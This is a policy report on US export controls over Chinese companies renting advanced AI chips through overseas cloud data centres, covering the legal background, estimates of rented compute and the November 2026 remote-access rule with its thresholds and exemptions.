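# Restricting Foreign Access to Cloud Computing Power: Whether US Controls Can Be Enforced, and When and How Widely to Apply Them

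## What are cloud controls, and why was renting a chip not treated as exporting it?

Cloud controls are government rules on who may use advanced computer chips remotely, rather than who may receive them. The United States began restricting sales of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could still rent time on them over the internet, often in data centres in Southeast Asia, and for four years no US rule directly addressed this. The first rule to do so, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect in November 2026. It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls.

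These companies rent cloud compute, which is computing power supplied over a network from chips that someone else owns and houses. The customer signs a contract, logs in, uploads data and a program, and collects the results. People also use it to run video games and financial simulations. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) notes that some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, still need a chip on site, but judges rented compute more than sufficient for training frontier AI models, the most capable at a given time.

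Renting suits training because training needs an enormous number of chips for a limited time. The developer starts with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, then repeatedly runs data through it, measures the error in its predictions and adjusts the weights slightly. A job requiring a million chip-days would take one chip about 2,700 years, but 20,000 chips working together could finish it in 50 days. Those chips usually have to be close together because they constantly exchange results, but the developer can be on another continent. When training ends, the developer downloads the weights, and the chips stay where they are for the next customer to rent. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

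### One rental, four places

Suppose a company in California designs an AI chip and has a factory in Taiwan make it. An operator based in Singapore buys several thousand of the chips, already mounted in servers, and installs them in a data centre in Malaysia. A company in Shanghai signs a contract with the operator, logs in from China and trains a model. Real deals look much like this. Tan cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had remote use of about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

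Four governments each have authority over part of the hypothetical transaction. The United States claims jurisdiction over the chip because it was designed in America and made with American technology. Malaysia can send inspectors into the building, Singapore can demand the operator's contracts and accounts, and China can compel the customer. The operator probably knows more than any of these governments, but even it may not know who ultimately owns its customer or what the customer is computing. The transaction is transnational in that the facts a regulator needs and the legal power to obtain them, as well as the parties themselves, are spread across several jurisdictions. The hardware crosses borders only at the start, while the service crosses them daily without passing through customs.

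### The export law behind it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), whose controls mostly apply to three kinds of event. An export sends an item out of the United States. BIS defines a reexport to include shipping an item covered by the EAR from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes the item's user or its use within a single foreign country. In the example, the shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia is a reexport. If the Singaporean operator later sold the servers to another firm in Malaysia, the sale would be an in-country transfer.

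American law can apply to a shipment that never enters the United States because jurisdiction attaches to the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers everything located in the United States and everything of US origin wherever it is. It also covers foreign-made goods if controlled US parts make up more than 25 per cent of their value, generally, or 10 per cent for a few heavily sanctioned destinations. Certain other foreign-made goods are covered because they are the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or of a plant built around such technology.

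That last category is the foreign direct product rule, and it is the most important one for chips. If the Taiwanese factory makes an advanced chip with the specified American technology, the chip can fall under US law even if no part of it was ever in the United States. The rule has several versions, each with its own tests of the item, its destination and sometimes its user. A version covers an item only if the item meets every required test. BIS added a version for advanced computing chips in October 2022.

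An item can be subject to the EAR and still need no licence. A licence is BIS's permission for a transaction, and BIS announces in advance whether it will judge applications with a presumption of approval, with a presumption of denial, or case by case. Several things can trigger the need for a licence.

The plainest trigger is the combination of item and destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into groups, and the most important here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. According to BIS's *Country Groups*, the list follows the State Department's embargo notices. It covers China, including Hong Kong. Macau is not in the group, so chip rules name it separately. BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 300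 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 4,800, which since 2023 has been enough on its own to put it in the most tightly controlled class.

An end-use control instead requires a licence because of what someone will do with the item, or for whom, wherever the item is going. It usually applies only if the exporter has "knowledge" of that use, but the EAR define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by choosing not to investigate. The Entity List names foreign parties that may not receive specified items without a licence. This requirement applies whenever a listed party takes part in the transaction, for instance as buyer or end user.

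In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a test based on where a company is headquartered. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) cited reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres outside China. BIS therefore began to require a licence for chips going to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a D:5 country (a "restricted company"), even if the chips were going to another country.

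In the case of the Malaysian data centre, the seller would have needed a licence if the Shanghai company had bought the chips itself or through a subsidiary in Singapore. But a Singaporean operator with Singaporean owners could buy the same chips without a licence and rent them to the Shanghai company straight away.

### Why BIS called it a service

The legal basis for that result predates the chip controls. In October 2008 a company asked BIS how the EAR applied to cloud computing and to "grid" computing, an earlier way of pooling computers in different places. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied on 13 January 2009 with an advisory opinion, a letter that applies the rules to the facts an applicant describes. BIS wrote that providing computing capacity was a service outside the EAR because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology"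 to the user.

The rest of the opinion follows largely from that step. The provider is not the exporter of computation results that a customer downloads, because the customer gets the main benefit from moving them. The service also falls outside the EAR, so the provider has no duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

BIS left exceptions. Software or manuals sent to the customer could count as exports if they were not publicly available. An American provider also needed a licence to knowingly help anyone, anywhere, build chemical or biological weapons, or support missile work in certain countries. Those restrictions cover services as well as goods, so even in 2009 classifying something as a service did not exempt it from all controls.

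When the letter was written, exporters could ship some computers without an individual licence on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria had no access to them, "either physically or computationally". BIS was therefore already restricting remote use as a condition of exporting hardware. But BIS said in the letter that the condition did not apply to cloud systems in which a job might run on any of many machines and nobody could tell which one a given user had reached. That practical reason applies poorly to a customer who reserves a known block of several thousand chips for months.

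Two more opinions extended the approach. In *Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports*, dated 11 January 2011 in the *Advisory Opinions* index of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), BIS concluded that a cloud provider did not need export licences for foreign IT staff merely because customers kept controlled data on its network. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) dealt with foreigners who run a program on an American server without downloading it. The user sends in data and gets processed data back, so no software is exported, though BIS said technology might be.

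This reading of the text is hard to fault, because exporting, reexporting and transferring all require an item that moves or changes hands, and a rental involves no such item. It is much weaker as policy for AI chips, because the chip controls exist to limit what a buyer can compute, and a renter can compute the same things. Nobody had raised that problem with BIS in 2008. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) points out that the opinions depend on particular facts, concern providers more than users, and were never a comprehensive set of rules for the cloud. Even so, Scott Wise, a trade lawyer at Crowell & Moring, observes that for nearly twenty years cloud companies have organised their compliance around the understanding that computing power is not an export.

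The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) knew of the gap early. One commenter on the October 2022 controls warned that Chinese users could move their workloads to computers in other countries, possibly including the United States. BIS answered in 2023 that it was "also concerned" and still considering a regulatory response. The legality of past rentals may not be entirely settled. Tan called them perfectly legal in May 2026, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes some of what BIS now asserts about earlier deployments as "significant but contestable".

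### Renting abroad and renting in the United States

A restricted company can rent American chips located in a third country or inside the United States. The computing is the same, but BIS has very different legal grounds for regulating each.

In the third-country route, someone must first ship the chips to Malaysia or Indonesia, which counts as an export or reexport. BIS can require a licence for that shipment and attach conditions about who may log in afterwards. Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Senate's version of the Remote Access Security Act, was therefore too sweeping about chips abroad when he said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners train models on them remotely. Tan notes that BIS could regulate foreign data centres through conditions on chip exports but historically chose not to. It has since begun to do so. A January 2026 rule on chip sales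 to China, published in the Federal Register, makes customer checks against unauthorised remote access one of the conditions for a licence. The November 2026 rule also regulates the hardware, requiring a licence for chips bound for data centres that will supply restricted companies with large amounts of compute.

On the US-based route, there may be no such shipment to regulate. An American cloud company that buys chips for a data centre in Virginia exports nothing, and Tan notes that the same is true of a foreign company's American subsidiary. The main attempt to regulate this route before 2026 used emergency powers over malicious cyber activity. In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. The Remote Access Security Act would go further by letting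 BIS require licences for remote access on either route.

It is unclear how much the US-based route matters. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably use it but finds little public information, and suggests that they prefer third countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home. If so, a rule that closed only the foreign route would push some of them towards American data centres. In *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) advised against controls on US companies renting chips to Chinese entities, partly because the headquarters test already dealt with the case that worried them most, Chinese cloud companies' own data centres abroad.

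### Chronology, October 2022 to November 2026

- 7 October 2022: BIS released its first broad controls on advanced chips and supercomputers for China.
- October 2023: BIS tightened the chip thresholds, added the headquarters test and asked for comments on regulating cloud providers.
- 29 January 2024: BIS proposed identity checks on the foreign customers of US cloud providers.
- September 2024: The House of Representatives passed a first version of the Remote Access Security Act, which stalled in the Senate.
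- October 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* eased chip shipments to pre-approved foreign data centres.
- 15 January 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, set out a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips.
- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
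- December 2025: Senators from both parties introduced a companion to the House's revived Remote Access Security Act.
- 12 January 2026: The House passed the revived bill by 369 votes to 22.
- 15 January 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened some chip exports to China to case-by-case review.
- 12 May 2026: The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, found that BIS's non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress, as Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, recount.
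- 31 May 2026: BIS confirmed that the headquarters test still applied to restricted companies' operations abroad.
- 16 November 2026: BIS filed the remote-access rule for public inspection; its own announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), carries the previous day's date and uses the administration's new name for AI.
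- 19 November 2026: The remote-access rule took effect and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

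## How much computing power do Chinese companies rent, and where?

Chinese companies probably rent computing power outside China equivalent to about a million Nvidia H100 chips, most of it in Southeast Asia. That would be more than a third of all the AI computing power they can use. The true figure could be half or twice as large, because cloud companies do not publish what they rent to Chinese customers and the US government has not required them to report it.

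Analysts use the H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022, as a common unit of computing power. They divide a chip's peak speed in eight-bit arithmetic by the H100's, so a B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5 "H100-equivalents". The unit can mislead because it ignores memory and software. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 estimate from a newsletter on Chinese technology, gives the example of the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The H20 is weak by this measure but arguably better than the H100 at running finished models.

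### The deals that reporters have found

The *Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, has remote access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. The report is unusual because it gives a chip count that ChinaTalk treats as confirmed. The evidence for other deals ranges in strength from company filings to one newspaper's unnamed sources.

Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, has the largest single deal with a published chip count. In December 2025 it agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider, according to Tan's paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That comes to $80,000 a chip. A second Tencent deal is less certain. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) describes a plan to lease about 6,000 GB300 chips, a newer Blackwell model, at an Indonesian site run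 by the British cloud company Nscale. The plan is part of about $3 billion of agreements between Nscale and Chinese customers, and the agreements are at different stages. The figures come from a *Financial Times* story that relied on unnamed sources, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) labels the story a "rumor" for that reason.

Nscale's dealings with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, are better documented. Nscale did not mention ByteDance directly in the documents it had to file as it prepared to sell shares in the United States, as Morales (2026) explains in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*. But a supporting document listed ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, as a significant customer. Spring brought in 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. That revenue came from 2,304 B200 chips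 in a Norwegian data centre, according to the *Financial Times* count cited by Dina (2026) in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*. Bloomberg later reported that ByteDance was also renting from Nscale in Iceland, according to Faisal (2026) in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs*.

The Carnegie paper reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, but there is no figure for how much computing power they use there. TechSpot adds that these offshore clusters typically use chips related to the H100 and the older A100, so the rented chips are not all Blackwell.

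The paper also mentions at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that "sought access" to restricted US technology through cloud services. Reuters identified eleven in 2024 from public tender documents in China. Four of them named Amazon's cloud service, and Amazon replied that it complied with US trade law. A tender is good evidence of what a buyer wanted, but it does not show whether anyone supplied it, or how much. These cases matter because of who the customers were, but they add almost nothing to an estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent.

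The four deals with a published chip count add up to about 25,600 Blackwell chips, or 64,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 6 per cent of the roughly one million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates, and Tencent's 6,000 chips in Indonesia may not be running yet. Most of the estimated total must therefore be at much larger sites, where nobody outside the contracts has counted the chips.

### From deals to a total

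ChinaTalk added up four sources of supply.

| Source of computing power | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chips smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
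| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figure for remote use came from a simulation. The author assigned a range of possible sizes to each known cluster, repeatedly drew a value from every range, and took the middle of the resulting totals. The inputs included clusters serving ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia, plus allowances for American, European and other Asian data centres based on tender documents and press reports. The author then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals.

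That multiplier is a guess, because there is no sample of undiscovered rentals to calculate it from. The range in the table reflects the author's uncertainty about the inputs, and the true figure could fall outside it if the list is missing a large cluster. A single revelation can also change this kind of estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's similar simulation of chips smuggled in 2025 had a middle estimate of 240,000, which rose to 312,000 after prosecutors revealed one scheme involving Supermicro servers.

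Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, made the one independent check of this figure by estimating how much computing power China's AI companies would need to train and run their models. Corvino also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two did not compare figures until both had finished, so the match is mildly reassuring, though Corvino admits to a lot of guesswork and says both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. The match also supports only the total, which could be the same if ChinaTalk had counted too many smuggled chips and too few rented ones.

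King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents of computing power. The lower figure comes from deals that journalists have reported, and King thinks the true number is probably near it if those reports are right. The upper figure is the most that Chinese companies could conceivably rent if they outbid everyone else, and King does not think they rent anything close to that much. To calculate it, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not run clouds left about 16 million, subtracting what the leading US AI developers use left 11 million, and further deductions left 9 million.

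*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives a middle estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, within a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This estimate covers smuggled chips, not rentals, and its closeness to King's floor is a coincidence. Epoch AI calls its figure roughly a third of China's total compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. Adding the 660,000 to ChinaTalk's figures for legal purchases and domestic production also gives about 2 million, so Epoch AI's total seems to leave out rentals, which would be additional.

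More recent work supports this. In November, Grunewald (2026) judged in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips together "probably make up almost half" of China's AI compute. Based on ChinaTalk's April figures, the share was 52 per cent.

The newest estimate is in a December 2026 report by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, as summarised in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026). Data centres in the United States provide about 13 per cent of China's remote access to American chips. ByteDance accounts for most of that and, by the report's forecast, will be renting the equivalent of 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from US cloud providers by the end of 2026.

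Those two findings imply a rough total. If ByteDance accounted for the whole American share, Chinese companies would be renting about 460,000 top Blackwell chips worldwide, or 1.15 million H100-equivalents, counting each as 2.5 H100s. If ByteDance accounted for just over half of that share, the total would be close to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The lower total is near the figure ChinaTalk gave eight months earlier, while the higher one would mean that renting had doubled since then. Either is believable given how fast companies have been building data centres.

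The distance from China to an overseas data centre should not hinder training, since only the chips need to be close together, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train in Southeast Asia already. ChinaTalk was therefore wrong to argue that latency, the delay as data travels between places, would probably prevent Chinese companies from using the rented chips for large-scale training. A reader raised this objection in the comments and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle, which seems more plausible. Separately, a million chips scattered over many sites cannot work as one machine, so the total is a poor guide to the largest model anyone could train.

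### Where the chips are

ChinaTalk found that projects in Southeast Asia contributed more to its estimate than those in any other region. The building boom is centred on Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Huxiu's *柔佛数据中心在运容量亚太第一，承接新加坡溢出需求* (2026), a Chinese business article on the state's data centres, puts their operating capacity at 1,110 megawatts in the first half of 2026, with only 0.7 per cent vacant. Land there costs between a twentieth and a fiftieth of the Singapore price, and electricity about half. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and has since allowed only small amounts of new capacity.

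Data centres in Malaysia use much less power than they have been approved for. The national power utility has approved 59 data centre projects with a combined capacity of 8.3 gigawatts and has connected 4.5 gigawatts of that, but the data centres were drawing only 1.054 gigawatts. An estimate of the number of chips based on approved capacity could therefore be about eight times too high.

The power figures also allow a rough check on the million H100-equivalents. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 120 kilowatts and counts as 180 H100-equivalents, so a million H100-equivalents would need nearly 700 megawatts before cooling. That is two-thirds of what all the data centres on the utility's list were using, and older chips would need more. Chinese companies also share those data centres with other users. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026)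 reports that American technology companies are investing billions in Malaysia too. A million H100-equivalents is therefore physically possible only if a good part of it is in Indonesia, Thailand, Japan, Europe and the United States.

The American share is the least certain of these. The Center for Technology and Statecraft estimates that ByteDance rents between 10,000 and 200,000 chips in the United States. If ByteDance makes up the whole American share and rentals elsewhere stay at the level implied by the Center's central figures, the United States supplies between 2 per cent and a third of China's remote access. The 13 per cent figure is a reasonable middle guess, but the range is too wide to show whether the American route is trivial or one of the main ones. This matters because the remote-access rule does not cover data centres in the United States.

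SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry, seems to think the American route is bigger. According to Rogelberg, it expects Chinese companies' investment in using US data centres to reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. At the $80,000 a chip that Tencent agreed to pay in Japan, the Center's range of 60,000 to 200,000 chips would cost $4.8 billion to $16 billion, so SemiAnalysis's figure matches only the top of that range or exceeds it. The two estimates may cover different things. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of SemiAnalysis note that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Spending on buildings and power equipment would raise the dollar figure but not the number of chips. Some of the computing may also be unrelated to developing AI models in China, since ByteDance still owns 19.9 per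 cent of TikTok's American business, which needs its own servers.

Existing contracts and forecasts suggest that Chinese companies will rent more computing power abroad. In May 2026 the Carnegie paper forecast that Chinese customers would take much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia, which they had reserved under contracts of five to seven years. In December, after the remote-access rule had taken effect, SemiAnalysis forecast that large Chinese cloud companies would double their leasing of overseas data centres between 2026 and 2029.

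### The August 2026 review

The US government did not have a clear picture either. In August 2026, the enforcement arm of BIS began to draw up two lists, according to a Bloomberg report recounted in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). One was of countries with black markets that move restricted chips into China. The other was of countries where Chinese companies used such chips remotely, an unusual subject for an enforcement office because these rentals were legal.

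Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July, prompted the review. It came close to the latest Anthropic and OpenAI systems on benchmarks. A senior White House official then publicly accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best hardware and of also using those chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. The official had not coordinated the accusation with the Commerce Department. BIS's enforcement team started its review a few days later.

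There is little evidence for Stanciuc's view that Kimi K3 proves Chinese companies could get Blackwell chips legally. The official alleged smuggling as well as renting, and gave no figures for either. In November Bloomberg reported on Chinese financing documents. According to Grunewald's summary, they describe Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, at least some of its computing power came from smuggled chips rented from a Chinese company, and a rule on foreign data centres would not have covered them. Analysts counting rentals have to classify such chips as either smuggled or rented to avoid counting them twice.

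The review came as US policy was changing. The Commerce Department had earlier shelved a draft rule that would have curbed chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, and BIS issued the remote-access rule three months after the review began.

### Which records would narrow the range

Public data on AI chips mostly track the hardware and don't show who rents it. SemiAnalysis finds strong signs of smuggling in trade statistics, such as the very high average value of Taiwanese-made servers that China records as imports. But Nanos and colleagues say their figures exclude chips sold to Malaysian companies and rented out remotely. Customs officers in Malaysia see the same shipment whether the eventual user is in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai. Epoch AI's database of chip owners doesn't show rentals either, because it assigns each chip to the cloud company that bought it, even if that company rents it out.

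Company accounts are only occasionally useful. Nscale made its filings because it wanted American investors, and even then a reader had to know that Spring belonged to ByteDance. ByteDance is private, so it does not publish the annual report that listed companies must file. The problem also affects estimates of data centre capacity inside China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published estimates differ by a factor of fifteen, partly because the biggest tenant and several of the largest landlords are not listed.

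The most useful record would list each provider's customers, their ultimate parent companies, the number and type of chips each customer has reserved, and the hours it has used them. It would list reservations and use separately, since a company may book capacity years before the data center opens. Providers must already have most of this information for billing. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power served companies headquartered in China, and none would answer. Those four percentages would allow a much more precise estimate for the American route, where the current range is twentyfold.

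ChinaTalk calls Chinese use of "neoclouds" abroad the least understood part of its estimate. These are newer, smaller companies, such as Nscale, that specialise in renting out AI chips. ChinaTalk suggests making Nvidia tell the government who is using the chips it sells to neoclouds in Southeast Asia, though Nvidia may not always know. But the biggest single unknown in ChinaTalk's total is the number of chips in a Johor cluster that the American company Oracle provides for ByteDance, which Oracle could disclose.

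## What does the November 2026 rule require, and what does it leave out?

The remote-access rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows the data centre will provide restricted companies with a large amount of computing power. It also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company. It leaves out data centres in the United States, because BIS has authority over exports, and a chip in Virginia can serve a customer in Shanghai without being exported. A bill in Congress would fill that gap, but it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

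The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the measure as an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately. Public comments are open until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change the details. In its announcement, BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

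### When a supplier needs a licence

The core of the rule is section 744.24, a new end-use control in the Export Administration Regulations. The earlier example of a Singaporean operator that buys chips made in Taiwan and rents them to a company in Shanghai shows how it works. Suppose for now that the data centre is in Norway, since chips going to Malaysia need a licence in any case.

Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing chips when it scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule. A chip made in Taiwan therefore stays under American jurisdiction wherever it goes. Section 744.24 covers the most powerful AI chips, the servers built around them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory as a separate product. The section has no de minimis exception, so a server maker that knows of the restricted use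 cannot rely on the usual allowance for foreign goods with few controlled American parts.

The seller needs a licence under this section only if it has "knowledge", at the time of the sale, that the data centre will serve restricted companies above a certain volume. As elsewhere in the regulations, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge. BIS also requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or a D:5 country, though they may not be able to find this out.

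The rule covers volumes over 12,000,000 TPP, added up across the chips concerned. The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked data centres". These are sites on a common network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so two halls in different towns that run as one system count as one. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to work out whether theirs are linked, and to consider separating the computing they sell to restricted companies from the rest. The firm also says industry should comment on the threshold and the method of counting.

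The rule does not make clear whether several small customers should be counted together or separately. In its preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers in one place to supplying "companies" and in another to supplying "an entity". Ten Chinese customers that each rent 100 H100s from the same data centre would exceed the limit together, though each alone would be far below it. The phrase "aggregate TPP" does not settle this, because it could mean the total across all customers or only across each customer's chips.

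A sale that meets all the conditions needs a licence, but BIS may well grant one. It will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than its policy on chip purchases. If the Shanghai company asked to buy the same chips for its own data centre in Norway, it would face a presumption of denial, which the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register left in place. The difference makes some sense because an operator can cut off a customer and still has the chips when the contract ends. But a customer may finish training a model before anyone intervenes.

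Operators often find customers after buying their chips. The operator in Norway might buy chips to serve European clients and sign up the Shanghai company a year later. The operator itself must then obtain a licence, even if it had no part in the original export and acquired the servers from someone else.

BIS can demand this without calling the rental an export because its regulations treat a change in an item's use within a foreign country as an in-country transfer. When a rental changes the chips' use, the operator has legally transferred them, even though they stay in their racks. BIS has not withdrawn its 2009 opinion that cloud computing is a service outside the regulations. The law firm Wiley Rein concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows that position considerably without overturning it.

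### What 12 million TPP amounts to

An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second. Multiplying by eight gives a TPP of about 15,800. BIS does not count the doubled speed that Nvidia also advertises, which assumes the chip can skip half the calculations because they involve zeros. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion eight-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 36,000. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 758 H100s or 333 B200s. At the $80,000 a chip that Tencent agreed to pay in Japan, 333 B200s would cost about $27 million.

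The table compares the threshold with the known rentals and with the cluster in China that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024. It rates every Blackwell chip as a B200.

| Cluster | Chips | Total TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 training cluster | 2,048 H800s | 32 million | 2.7 |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | 83 million | 6.9 |
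| ByteDance, Norway | 2,304 B200s | 83 million | 6.9 |
| Tencent, Indonesia (planned) | 6,000 GB300s | 216 million | 18 |
| Tencent, through a Japanese provider | 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 |

All four rentals are far above the threshold. BIS could have set it several times higher and still caught every deal for which reporters have found a chip count.

A cluster just under the threshold is still useful. Developers usually do much of their training in 16-bit arithmetic, in which a B200 can perform 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they might achieve 40 per cent of that speed in practice. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, 330 B200s would perform 330 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million operations, or about 2.3 × 10²⁴. A developer that did all the work in eight-bit arithmetic could perform up to twice as many.

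That is close to what DeepSeek-V3 required. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active weight per token, or fragment of text. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active weights and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. A cluster of 758 chips would need about five months to do the same work. DeepSeek-V3 was among the best openly available models when it came out, and DeepSeek built its well-known reasoning model, R1, on it.

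Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, about 16 times what the 330-chip cluster under the threshold could do in 90 days. The leading American developers no longer publish such figures, but some now have sites with more than 100,000 Blackwell chips. A site with 100,000 B200s, running for 90 days at the same efficiency, would perform 7 × 10²⁶ operations, 300 times as many as the 330-chip cluster. The threshold therefore rules out training anything like a current frontier model from scratch at one site, but it still allows training a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 or adapting a larger existing one. As training methods improve, the same 330 chips will produce better models.

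TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not limit a customer's total computing. A restricted company can rent 330 B200s for three years without triggering section 744.24, while an operator that supplied it with 400 for a week would exceed the threshold.

BIS wrote that it also wanted to stop restricted companies from running advanced models, which takes fewer chips than training them. DeepSeek disclosed in early 2025 that it served all its users with an average of about 1,800 H800s, only 2.4 times the threshold. The count also applies to each data centre or linked group, not each customer, so a company's rentals from unconnected operators are not added together. This matters little for training, because the chips have to work closely together, but it matters more for running models, because separate sites can serve separate users.

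### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the programs that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show each person. It reasoned that they "do not pose the same national security threat" as other advanced AI. The exemption spares a large and mostly harmless business, but it makes the rule harder to apply to ByteDance, the biggest customer in several of the known rentals.

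ByteDance relies on recommender systems to run TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin, and it also develops language models. A B200 chip can do either kind of work and can switch between them within a day. Whether ByteDance's Norwegian cluster needs a licence therefore depends on what ByteDance computes there, which nobody can work out from the number of chips or the name on the contract. The two kinds of work are also becoming harder to distinguish technically, since some newer recommender systems use the same kind of neural network as language models.

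### Five countries with a licence requirement of their own

BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips sent to or transferred within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. This requirement depends on the destination, so it applies regardless of what the seller knows or how much computing power restricted companies will rent. In the original example, the Singaporean operator's data centre is in Malaysia, so its supplier needs a licence even if every customer is Malaysian. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

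Diversion usually means that chips disappear from the place where the buyer was supposed to install them, which is smuggling, a different problem from renting. The requirement helps with both, since BIS can ask about customers before the chips arrive, and most of the known computing power that Chinese companies rent is in Southeast Asia. Brazil's place on the list is surprising because none of the known rentals are there.

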